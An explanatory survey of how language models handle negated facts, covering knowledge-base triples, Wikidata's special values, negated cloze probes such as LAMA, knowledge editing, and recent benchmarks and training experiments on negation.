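# Negated facts and knowledge of what is not the case in language models

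## Triples, fill-in-the-blank tests and knowledge editing

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It learns facts in the process, so most models will complete "The capital of Spain is" with "Madrid". A *negated fact* is a true statement that something does not hold, such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain". Some researchers question trained models about what is not the case. Others work on *knowledge editing*, which means changing a trained model's answer about one fact without changing the rest, and ask whether an edit can add "X is not Y" to a model at all. Both groups took their notion of a fact from databases, and that notion barely allows for negation.

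### Triples

A knowledge base is a database that stores facts about people, places and things as *triples*. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Spain, capital, Madrid). *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a triple as an element of E × P × (E ∪ L), where E is a set of entities (Marie Curie, Warsaw), P a set of relations (place of birth) and L a set of literal values such as dates and numbers. A knowledge base is then a finite set of triples. A triple has no slot for "not", and it is either in the set, where it counts as an assertion, or absent.

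Putting a negation sign in front of a triple negates the fact, as in ¬(Spain, capital, Paris). *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two forms. A grounded negative statement, ¬(s, r, o), rules out a single object, as in "Bruce Willis was not born in the U.S." A universally negative statement, ¬∃o (s, r, o), rules out every object, as in "Elizabeth I of England had no children."

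Knowledge bases omit negative statements mostly because there are too many of them. Stephen Hawking, for example, studied at four institutions and not at thousands of others. Some projects do include a few negations. ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts, has a relation called NotCapableOf, which yields triples like (tree, NotCapableOf, walk). The "not" is part of the relation's name, so software has to learn separately that NotCapableOf is the opposite of CapableOf. By Razniewski and colleagues' count, less than 2% of ConceptNet is negative.

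### One object or many

How much we can infer from a negated fact depends on the relation. A *functional relation*, such as place of birth, allows only one object per subject. If Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, she was not born in Paris, Kraków or anywhere else, so one positive triple implies thousands of negated facts. The inference is much weaker in the other direction. "Marie Curie was not born in Paris" rules out one city but doesn't indicate which of the others is correct.

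"Languages spoken" is a multi-valued relation. Someone who speaks Polish may or may not speak French, and someone who doesn't speak Italian may speak any combination of other languages.

Some relations are functional only at a given moment. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) call these "temporal functional" in *WikiFactDiff* and list population, head of state and capital among them. "Bonn is not the capital" is true of Germany today but was false of West Germany in 1980. Also, "functional" means at most one object, not exactly one. Everybody has a date of birth, but a living person has no date of death. If someone did not die in 2019, they may have died in another year or still be alive.

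### What a missing triple means

Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base that lists only Poland under Marie Curie's citizenship. Under the *closed-world* reading, any triple missing from the knowledge base is false, so the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no". Under the *open-world* reading, a missing triple is merely unknown, and so is the answer. They point out that neither reading is satisfactory. If the knowledge base contains only positive triples, the open-world reading never gives the answer "no". The closed-world reading gives it too often. Curie also held Russian and French citizenship, for example, but the answer for both would be "no".

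The partial completeness assumption is a compromise. If a subject has at least one object listed for a relation, the list is treated as complete. If it has none, no conclusion is drawn about missing objects. This is safe for functional relations, which have only one object per subject, but for Curie's citizenships it repeats the closed-world mistake of treating missing facts as false. Most large knowledge bases built from the web use the open-world reading, so the absence of (Spain, capital, Paris) does not mean that the triple is false.

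Many tests of language models take their facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base. According to Wikimedia's *JSON* documentation, a Wikidata entry can hold an actual value, "somevalue" (there is a value, but it is unknown) or "novalue" (there is none). *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, a study of how contributors use these options, quotes Wikidata's own examples. Elizabeth I has "no value" for child, which records that she had no children. William Shakespeare has an "unknown value" for date of birth, because he had one but no record of it survives. An empty field, by contrast, may only mean that nobody has filled it in.

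"No value" is a universal negation, so it cannot express that Paris is not the capital of Spain, because Spain does have a capital. The closest thing to a grounded negation is the "deprecated" rank, which contributors use to mark a claim as wrong without deleting it. For example, the year 1504 for Dürer's print "The Lamentation" has this rank. But Arnaout and colleagues found that deprecated claims are mostly errors from imported sources, rather than negations deliberately collected because they are interesting.

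Contributors use the two special values rarely and sometimes confuse them. In a random sample with 61.8 million statements, *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* counted 3,857 cases of "no value" and 5,139 of "unknown value". An eighteenth-century literary work, "Les amours de Cartouche", had "no value" for its author, which would mean that nobody wrote it. *Wikidata Constraints on MARS (Extended Technical Report)* (2020) also raises the question of whether "no value" means no value at all or only none under the same qualifiers, which are details (such as dates) that limit when a statement holds.

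### From a prompt to a probability

A language model contains no list of triples that one could search for a missing entry. What it offers is a probability for every possible next word. The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a vector **h**, a list of numbers that sums up the context at the position to fill. Multiplying **h** by a learned matrix W and adding a learned vector **b** gives a score z for each token in the vocabulary V. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

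$$p(w_i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

If a vocabulary consists of three cities with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. To write a longer answer, a model picks a token, adds it to the prompt and repeats the calculation.

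Two properties of softmax matter for negated facts. It gives every token a probability above zero, so it never rules anything out completely. The probabilities also always sum to one, so making a model less likely to say one thing makes it more likely to say something else, even if nobody has chosen what. If the first city's score drops from 2 to 0, its probability falls to 21%, and the second city's rises from 24% to 58% although its own score has not changed.

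### Fill-in-the-blank tests

A *cloze probe* reads a fact from this distribution by having the model fill in a blank, usually the object of a triple. The cloze format dates back to Taylor in 1953 (*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, 2021). An early and widely used version for language models is LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) by writing one sentence template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then inserting the subject and blanking out the object. They took up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations, along with facts from three other sources. They define a model as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can predict "Florence" in "Dante was born in ___".

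The models they tested included BERT, a 2018 Google model that can use the words on both sides of a blank. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) lists the larger BERT's answers for "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", with log probabilities of −1.2 for Moscow, −1.6 for Kiev and −2.5 for Odessa. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are roughly 30%, 20% and 8%, with the remaining 42% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Moscow is correct and ranks first, so the model passes, even though it gave Moscow less than a third of the total probability.

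LAMA counts a fact as known at level k if the model ranks the right object among the top k of about 21,000 candidate tokens. When a relation has several true objects, they compete for the same probability, so Petroni and colleagues remove the other valid objects from the ranking when they test one of them. The test measures whether true objects rank high, not whether the model treats any particular false object as false. Its designers also argue that the score is only a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different wording of the template may bring out a fact that the first one missed.

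### Four states towards a claim

Take a single claim of the form (s, r, o). A model could be in at least four states towards it. It could accept the claim, or deny it, which means believing that the claim is false. It could suspend belief, holding neither the claim nor its negation although it has information that bears on the matter. Or it could never have represented the claim at all. "Believing" is shorthand here for a stable pattern of answers. Each state should lead to different behaviour when somebody asks an open question or a true-or-false question:

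| State | Example of the claim | Proper answer to the open question | True or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Where was she born? "Warsaw" | "True" |
| Denial | Bruce Willis was born in the U.S. | In which country was he born? "Germany", or else "Not the U.S., but I don't know where" | "False" |
| Suspension of belief | Shakespeare was born on 23 April 1564 | On what day was he born? "No record survives; his baptism was on 26 April 1564" | "The evidence doesn't settle it" |
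| Never represented | ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 (for a model whose training text ends in 2021) | When did ChatGPT come out? "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

A model that denies a statement can properly answer the open question in two ways, because it may or may not know the truth. The last two rows are hard to tell apart from a short reply, but further questioning should reveal the difference. A model that suspends belief about Shakespeare's birthday can name the candidate dates and the evidence, while a model that has never come across ChatGPT has nothing to add.

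A cloze probe is poorly suited to separating these four states because it returns a ranking in all of them, since softmax always puts some token first. Kassner and Schütze identify as a key problem that the LAMA setup gives models no way to admit ignorance. They also found that the models they tested had difficulty distinguishing guesses with some basis in the training text from guesses with none. Low probability is also a poor sign of denial, because nearly every token has a low probability in nearly every sentence. Equal probabilities are ambiguous too. If "Moscow" and "Kiev" are equally likely as a birthplace, the model is presumably undecided, but if "Russian" and "Ukrainian" are equally likely as a language someone speaks, it may accept both. A true-or-false question allows the answer "false", but it still forces a choice unless the wording allows a third reply.

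### The standard edit

Knowledge editors inherit the triple along with its missing slot. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, state the usual task as replacing one object with another. Writing s for the subject, it is

$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

For instance, an edit can change (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) to (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). The new object o\* is the *edit target*, the word or phrase that the editor trains the model to produce. Many methods do this by changing some of the model's weights directly. Cohen and colleagues also describe injecting facts that the model did not have before. In a functional relation, an injection fills an empty slot, (s, r, ∅) → (s, r, o\*), and in a multi-valued relation, it adds o\* to the existing objects.

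The usual tests follow from the formula. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model produces o\* when prompted for it. A paraphrase test repeats the check with reworded prompts, and a specificity test checks whether unrelated facts have stayed the same. One edit in CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, changes the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. After a successful edit, the model should answer "Rome" to several phrasings of the question, and its answers about other museums should stay the same.

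Replacement and injection both require someone to supply o\*. Ammar Khodja and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, existing editing algorithms and datasets covered only replacement. They built a much broader dataset by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata, but when cleaning the data they discarded every triple with "no value", "some value" or a deprecated rank. These are most of the ways Wikidata can record a negation.

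A negated fact does not fit the formula. "Messi does not play for Paris Saint-Germain" gives s, r and the old object o, but not the new object o\*. The true successor could be any other club, or no club if he has retired. The sentence also leaves open whether the model should adopt a new belief (which belief revision theory calls revision) or only give up the old one (contraction). To use a standard editor anyway, someone has to choose a substitute club that the sentence doesn't mention, or enter "not Paris Saint-Germain" as the object, as if it were the name of a team.

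## What models answer when asked what is not the case

The simplest way to ask a model what is not the case is to add "not" to a fill-in-the-blank test. Kassner and Schütze did this in 2019 with 42,867 sentences from the LAMA test, changing "The theory of relativity was developed by ___", for example, to "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". They gave both versions to two sizes of BERT, two versions of the older model ELMo, and Transformer-XL. These models are unlike current chatbots, but the weaknesses of the test's design still matter because many later tests follow it.

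### Negated LAMA

Kassner and Schütze assumed that a sentence and its negation should have different correct answers, so they measured how similar the models' answers to the two were. One measure was how often the top answer stayed the same. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the model ranked all the candidate words with and without "not". It is 100% if the rankings are identical.

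| Facts | ELMo 5.5B: rank correlation | ELMo 5.5B: same top answer | BERT-large: rank correlation | BERT-large: same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 96.0% | 22.9% | 88.3% | 20.1% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 93.0% | 56.5% | 47.2% | 22.7% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 96.3% | 89.4% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 96.2% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 54.2% |
| ConceptNet | 96.2% | 53.5% | 88.6% | 31.3% |

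They concluded that the models are poor at distinguishing positive from negative sentences. In their best-known example, BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". When they added the negation, the log probability of "fly" rose from −0.5 to −0.3 (about 61% to 74%, again assuming natural logarithms).

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model handled "not" perfectly, by moving the true answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom and leaving all the other words in order. With *n* candidates, the rank correlation would still be

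$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

If a model moved only the correct answer from first to last among the roughly 21,000 candidates in LAMA, the rank correlation would still be 99.97%. A reviewer also doubted the measure, and Kassner and Schütze added a control. They paired sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, such as "Einstein born in ___", with sentences that had the same template but a different answer, such as "Newton born in ___". Changing the subject usually altered the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did, except for birth dates and the one-to-one relations. But we would expect the same result from a model that understood negation, since "not" only requires it to demote one word.

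The top answers are more informative, and the results are more mixed. BERT-large changed its top answer more than half the time in every group except the many-to-many relations. Some of these changes were clear successes. After "Lexus is not owned by", the model's top three words were Ferrari, Fiat and BMW. Others are harder to count as successes. BERT-large did best by rank correlation on the one-to-one relations, which include capitals, but its top predictions after "The capital of X is not" were words like "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze count these as appropriate, because such sentences are more common than "The capital of X is not Paris". These completions are good English, but they don't show which cities the model takes not to be the capital.

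Counting every repeated answer as a failure is also inaccurate. If a model wrongly completes "He died in" with "Paris", then completing "He did not die in" with "Paris" is correct. Later researchers therefore count an error only when the model's top completion of the negated sentence is the word that would make the affirmative sentence true.

### Training models to avoid the original answer

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used this error rate to test a remedy in *Understanding by Understanding Not*. Before any extra training, the smaller BERT had an error rate of 21.4% on the negated Wikidata facts. The same model completed only 29.1% of the positive sentences correctly. If it had ignored "not", it would have given the same answers to both versions, and its error rate would also have been 29.1%. Its actual error rate was about three quarters of that.

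Their method penalises the original answer directly. They took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them with grammatical rules, and showed BERT each original followed by its negation with one word blanked out: "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the original word, "soul", the penalty is

$$L = -\log(1 - p)$$

At *p* = 0.9 the penalty is about 2.3, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.01. Training therefore lowers the original word's probability without specifying a replacement. The original sentence has to be included because a negated sentence taken from an arbitrary text might well be true. When Hosseini and colleagues left it out, the method performed poorly. They also trained on pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first, so that the model would keep its ordinary predictions.

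The error rate on the Wikidata facts fell to 11.9%, and the average over LAMA's four sources fell from about 9% to 4%. Accuracy on the positive sentences hardly changed. BERT had answered "Apple" when asked who does not develop iOS, and after training it answered "Microsoft". But for "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", the answer changed from "Paris" to "vain". This is another grammatical completion that doesn't name a place, but it still counts as a success in the error rate.

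Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to judge how sentences follow one another, without penalising any particular answer. In one task, for example, the model had to accept "It didn't display any images" after "The computer screen stayed blank" and reject "It displayed some images". In another, it saw only the opening sentence and predicted whether the next one would contain a negation. Training on the first task cut the error rate on the negated Wikidata facts from 22.3% to 2.4% for the smaller BERT and from 11.4% to 0.3% for the smaller RoBERTa.

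Rezaei and Blanco warn against reading much into these figures, because a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering at random whenever a sentence contains a negation. After training on both tasks together, the larger RoBERTa made errors on only 0.8% of the negated Wikidata sentences, but its accuracy on the positive ones had fallen from 15.5% to 3.7%. It therefore had few correct answers left to repeat wrongly in the negated sentences. Most of their other models kept their accuracy, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their results. Still, a low error rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned that Madrid is the wrong answer, since a model that no longer produces "Madrid" at all would also avoid the error.

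### What current models do

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarizes *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were often insensitive to negation. Larger models were no better or even worse, and only training on instructions eased this pattern.

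The most extensive recent test of the kind comes from Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They started from six existing benchmarks, two for each of three kinds of question:

- **Facts:** PopQA ("What is the capital of India?") and RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built to test knowledge editing. RippleEdits supplies sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is ___".
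- **Reasoning:** PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which supply documents about invented people and places.
- **Images:** GQA and PTR, with questions like "What is the color of the clean shirt?"

Yoon and colleagues negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", using grammatical rules that changed nothing else in the question. This produced 126,756 pairs. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna check that each negated question was grammatical, had one clear reading and negated the whole of the original claim. It rejected 21,708 pairs, mostly for failing the last condition. "Never" caused most of those failures because it adds a claim about other times, and a city that is not the capital now may once have been. About half of the remaining 105,048 pairs come from the two factual benchmarks. The final scores come from a test portion of 52,743 pairs.

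The scoring has three steps. The first measures accuracy on the original questions. The *answer change rate* is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model gave a different answer after the negation. The *category preservation rate* is the share of those changed answers that were still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question was about a capital. Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that in earlier work, a wrong answer could come either from the negation or from not knowing the fact. Limiting the last two scores to questions the model first answered correctly deals with this problem.

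| Model | Answer change, PopQA | Answer change, RippleEdits | Answer change, average | Category preservation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 40.8% | 14.1% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 58.1% | 31.1% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.2% | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.3% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 56.2% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
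| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 43.6% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 51.0% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

After answering a question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated their answers less often, unlike in 2023. The open-weight 27-billion-parameter Gemma changed its answer more often than either commercial model. The averages cover all six benchmarks, except for Llama and OLMo, which can't process images. The eight models tested do not include the strongest systems of late 2026, so the figures may overstate the problem for those systems.

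GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the answers, including its own. This is probably not a serious flaw. Yoon and colleagues compared its judgements of Gemma's answers with those of three human annotators, and it agreed with the majority on repetition 98% of the time. A bigger limitation is that a changed answer can pass without being correct, because the scorer was told to ignore factual accuracy when it judged the category. For example, a model would pass if it answered "Poland" when asked where Marie Curie was a citizen and "France" when asked where she was not, although she was a citizen of both. This can't happen in the same way in PhantomWiki, where Yoon and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer.

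### Why repetition rises with confidence

Across the six models with open weights, Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when asked for something that was not the answer. They measured confidence by the average log probability of the words in the original answer, and the strength of the link varied from model to model. For example, a model that is sure of the capital of Spain would be more likely to name it when asked for a city that is not the capital.

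Their explanation is that "not" lowers the score of the original answer and raises that of a substitute, but the models don't use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The answer then changes only if the shift is larger than the original answer's lead. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 3 points in the scores that go into softmax, and "not" shifts the difference by 4 points towards "Paris". "Paris" then leads by 1, and the answer changes. If "Madrid" had led by 6, the same shift would have left it 2 points ahead, and the model would still have answered "Madrid". The answer change rate counts only the first case, even though negation shifted the scores equally in both.

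If this is right, training a model to make larger corrections when it is more confident in its answer should help. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3-12B with PopQA questions. They amplified the model's own response to "not" until another word ranked above the original answer, by a margin that grew with the model's confidence. They then trained the model to match the result. The answer change rate rose from 58% to 97% on PopQA and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. More than 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind.

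They also tried the kind of penalty that Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT. It raised the change rate on PopQA to almost 100%, but the share of changed answers in the right category fell from nearly 100% to 54%. The old error rate would not have shown this drop. Ordinary training on example answers taught Gemma to repeat the same few substitutes.

Part of the link with confidence may arise because any small rewording of a question can change a low-confidence answer, whether or not it adds a negation. One could test this by adding a word that doesn't change the question's meaning and counting how often the answer changes. The three metrics have no such baseline, so some of the changes at low confidence could be instability rather than a response to "not".

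Yoon and colleagues also noticed that models have favourite answers to negated questions. If a model's favourite answer to "What is not the capital of ...?" were "Paris", that answer would be right for Spain and wrong for France. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 53% of the time when the original answer differed from the favourite, and 34% when they matched. The first rate was higher in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that they compared.

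Part of this gap may come from how they chose the favourite, which was the most frequent answer to the same negated test questions. If a model keeps answering "football player" when asked about football players, those repetitions can make "football player" its favourite. But they also found neurons in the models that promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was, which suggests that the preference is real.

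### Are the questions too strange?

The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless right answers, and hardly anyone would ask it. Someone who received it in a message might assume the "not" was a typo and reply "Madrid". If models do the same, giving the same answer with and without the "not" may reflect a guess about what the user meant rather than a failure to process the negation.

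Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, made a related objection to the original test, based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. "Birds cannot fly" is false of birds in general, but someone might say it as a joke, in a quiz, or while looking at ostriches. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but people have little reason to say it. A model trained to predict text might therefore complete "Birds cannot" with "fly" even if it had learned what "cannot" means.

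Some evidence from outside the tests supports this. Portele, Boila and colleagues, in *Pragmatic reasoning in context*, note that people, too, seem to process negation more easily when it suits the context. *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that most text on the web answers positive questions, such as how to do something or where to go. The study found that GPT-3 had difficulty with negated questions, and it proposed giving the model instructions and worked examples to help.

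Gubelmann and Handschuh built a test in which the context leaves less room for doubt:

> Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___.

Here "sail" is plainly wrong. The test was made hard by filling in activities that the model itself had predicted for a person with that name and job. If a model's first guess was that Jessica likes to draw, the test stated that she doesn't like to draw. The results were much more optimistic than those of earlier studies. However, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) repeated the test with added controls, and several models that had looked sensitive to negation, including BERT-large, did not pass. Supplying a context rules out one explanation for failure, but it also gives a model new cues to rely on.

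The benchmark of Yoon and colleagues is open to the same objection. They instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to judge grammar, not naturalness, and to keep questions that would be unusual in ordinary conversation, such as "What is by no means the capital of India?" They also built a variant, labelled "incorrect_option", that made the request through an instruction, but they removed it from the benchmark. Scores on that variant would have been useful here, because an explicit request for a wrong option is hard to mistake for a typing error. The link with confidence doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that is confident in the answer "Madrid" may also be more likely to treat it as the answer the user wants.

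The category preservation rates rule out the strongest version of the claim that models ignore negation. When the models changed their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were of the right kind. Random disruption would not so reliably replace one city with another. In these cases the models evidently answered the odd question as it was asked, by giving a substitute. But the rate covers only the answers that changed, so it doesn't explain why models repeated their original answers in the remaining cases. Those repeats could come from misread questions, weak corrections or both.

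Better evidence on that point comes from sentences in which a slip is implausible. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", which is an ordinary way to describe something and needs the "not" to convey its meaning. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families on 648 pairs of positive and negated prompts, and compared the scores of two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal".

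They calculated two figures from those scores. Write Δ for the lead of "mammal" over "frog". *Accuracy* on the negated prompts is the share of cases in which Δ is above zero, so the model prefers the right word. *Sensitivity* is the share in which adding "not" raises Δ at all:

$$\Delta_{\text{negated}} > \Delta_{\text{positive}}$$

If "frog" leads by 5 points without the negation and by 1 point with it, the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrong. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on the positive prompts and 45% to 58% on the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Sensitivity was 95% to 98%. So the word "not" nearly always moved the scores in the right direction, but about half the time it didn't move them far enough.

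This result counts against both simple accounts. A model that ignored negation could not have such high sensitivity. Strange questions can't explain all the failures either, because failures persist in a sentence that makes sense. The result doesn't show how much the strangeness adds in the chat models that Yoon and colleagues tested, which were trained to guess what users want.

Telling a model that the negation is deliberate could show whether it misunderstands negation or merely doubts that the user meant it. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tried prompts that warn about negation and prompts that give the model a persona. The best gain in overall accuracy was 3.17%, although accuracy on items they call distractor negation rose by up to 25.14%. If models mostly understood negation and only doubted the user's intent, a warning should have raised overall accuracy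 by more than 3%. Yoon and colleagues asked different questions, though, so someone would still have to try the warning on "What is not the capital of Spain?"

### True-or-false questions

Asking "Is it true that Paris is the capital of Spain?" avoids much of the trouble with asking "What is not the capital of Spain?" The yes-or-no question is natural and has one right answer, and a model can't pass just by naming some other city. It also comes closer to testing whether a model denies a false claim, because "No" at least responds to a particular claim. A model that answers "Paris" to the open question may have produced a likely city name without encoding whether Paris is the capital of Spain.

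A model can correctly answer "No" only because it tends to say "No". Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements with words like "probably" and "might". One question was whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that Savir might be there. Most models leaned towards "Yes" or towards "No" regardless of the logic. To expose this, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and those whose right answer is "No", and took the lower figure. A model that always says "No" may get half the questions right, but it scores zero on this measure. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

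Accuracy also depended on how the negation was worded. Some questions used a negative adjective, as in "Is it incorrect that ...?", and others used "not", as in "Is it not correct that ...?" Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points. The version with "not" is another odd question, because it can sound like a request for agreement. But the general lean towards one answer also appeared in questions without any negation, so this ambiguity can't be its only cause.

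These questions were about logic, not facts, and most of the models had open weights, so the scores don't carry over to "Paris is not the capital of Spain", but the method does. If a model answers "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of Spain, that is evidence of denial only if it also answers "Yes" for Madrid and keeps both answers when the wording changes. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, give another reason to vary the format. They asked Qwen3-4B which part of a sentence a "not" applies to. It was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out the words, but only 33% when it had to give just the last of them.

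*Not What You Meant* (2026) describes a test that lets models answer "cannot be determined". In some scenarios, a diagnostician infers each of two faults from the absence of the other, so the facts don't settle which one is present. When the prompt stated how to treat such cases, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 94.8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a general blindness to negation. Most of its mistakes came under a rule that leaves such cases undefined. The model correctly recognised that the two faults were undetermined, but then treated them as false in the next step.

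## Whether negative knowledge is stored or worked out from positive facts

Suppose a model answers "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of Spain, and keeps that answer when the wording changes. It could have got there in two ways. It may have read "Paris is not the capital of Spain", or something close to it, and stored the statement. Or it may have stored only "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and worked out the rest, since a country has one capital and Paris is not Madrid:

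$$(s, r, o) \;\wedge\; r \text{ is functional} \;\wedge\; o' \neq o \;\Rightarrow\; \neg(s, r, o')$$

Testing a model on an unfamiliar denial might show whether it stores negative facts or infers them, which a question about Paris can't do. Hardly any text mentions that Ulaanbaatar is not the capital of Spain, so a model that relies on stored denials has none to use, while a model that infers them can handle Ulaanbaatar the same way as Paris.

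Stored and inferred denials should also behave differently when the positive fact changes. Suppose Spain moves its capital to Seville and a developer trains the model on that one fact. If the model infers its denials, it should start denying that Madrid is the capital and stop denying that Seville is, without further training. If it stores them, it may now say that Seville is the capital but still keep its old denial that Seville is the capital.

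A typical error of inference is to treat a relation as allowing only one value when it allows several. A model that has learned that Marie Curie was Polish, for example, will deny that she was French if it treats citizenship this way. A model can also pass more crudely, by answering "No" to any claim that sounds unfamiliar. This works for Ulaanbaatar, but the model would also deny true facts that are obscure.

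These predictions are hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders don't know what text it was trained on, so some researchers have trained small models from scratch on invented facts.

### An invented world of 200 subjects

Kassner and Schütze ran such an experiment alongside their negated version of LAMA. They wrote a corpus with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", using 200 subjects and 10 pairs of antonymous adjectives. The subjects fell into 10 groups of 20, and members of a group shared the same properties. BERT could therefore learn that "good" excludes "bad" and that subjects in the same group resemble each other.

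For 70% of the subjects, the training text included every true sentence, positive and negative. For the other 30%, it included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and BERT was tested on the missing sentences. For example, if BERT had read "x is good", it should have been able to complete "x is not ___" with "bad".

The model mostly failed on held-out sentences, where its accuracy was 0.2, compared with 0.9 on sentences in the training text. Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further, to label sentences as true or false. They made the false sentences by adding or removing "not" in true ones. After fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out sentences was 1.0.

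BERT memorised negated facts easily but didn't learn to derive them. Half the sentences in this corpus were negative, so the failure can't be due only to the rarity of negated sentences in ordinary text, which Kassner and Schütze suspect is one reason models do badly on negation. The failure also wasn't specific to negation, because BERT did equally badly in the other direction, when it had read "x is not bad" and had to produce "x is good".

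The figure of 0.2 is a little puzzling because the appendix describes test accuracy as levelling off at around 0.5. Guessing would give 0.5, since half the adjectives correctly fill any blank. Either number means that BERT failed to generalise, but 0.2 would be worse than guessing. BERT could score below chance by completing "x is not ___" with adjectives from the sentences about what x is, much as BERT-large completed "Birds cannot" with "fly".

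The jump to 1.0 also needs careful interpretation, because fine-tuning changed two things at once. It replaced an open blank with a choice between two labels, and it showed BERT false sentences marked as false, which are rare in ordinary text. The result shows that a network of this size can learn the rule, but not that the pretrained model already had it.

### A larger invented world

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) followed up with *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, which trained BERT on a separate corpus for each of six logical rules, using 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. The negation rule linked pairs like "Jupiter is big" and "Jupiter is not small". For this rule, BERT completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly but only 20.5% of the held-out ones. It scored over 98% on held-out facts for symmetry (if a is married to b, then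 b is married to a) and 80.5% for implication.

With 1,000 attributes to choose from, 20.5% is still far better than guessing. When Kassner and colleagues reduced the number of attributes to 125, which gave BERT far fewer combinations to learn, precision rose to 91%. Despite this apparent success at inference, they concluded from another test that BERT had learned which words go together as opposites, and not a general concept of negation. In that test, they added attributes that had no antonyms, along with random facts about them, some with "not" and some without, and then added or removed the "not". In 38% of cases, BERT was prone to predict both "x is b" and "x is not b".

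"Big" has an opposite, "small", but Madrid has no opposite among cities. To work out that Paris is not the capital of Spain, a model needs the general rule that a country has only one capital, and it needs to know which other relations follow the same rule. BERT was poor at the similar task of telling which relations are symmetric. It treated nearly all of them as symmetric, and after training on counterexamples it recognised only 15% of held-out non-symmetric facts as such. Kassner and colleagues didn't test functional relations, which allow only one answer, but a model that overgeneralised in the same way would assume that a person can have only one citizenship and deny that Curie was a French citizen.

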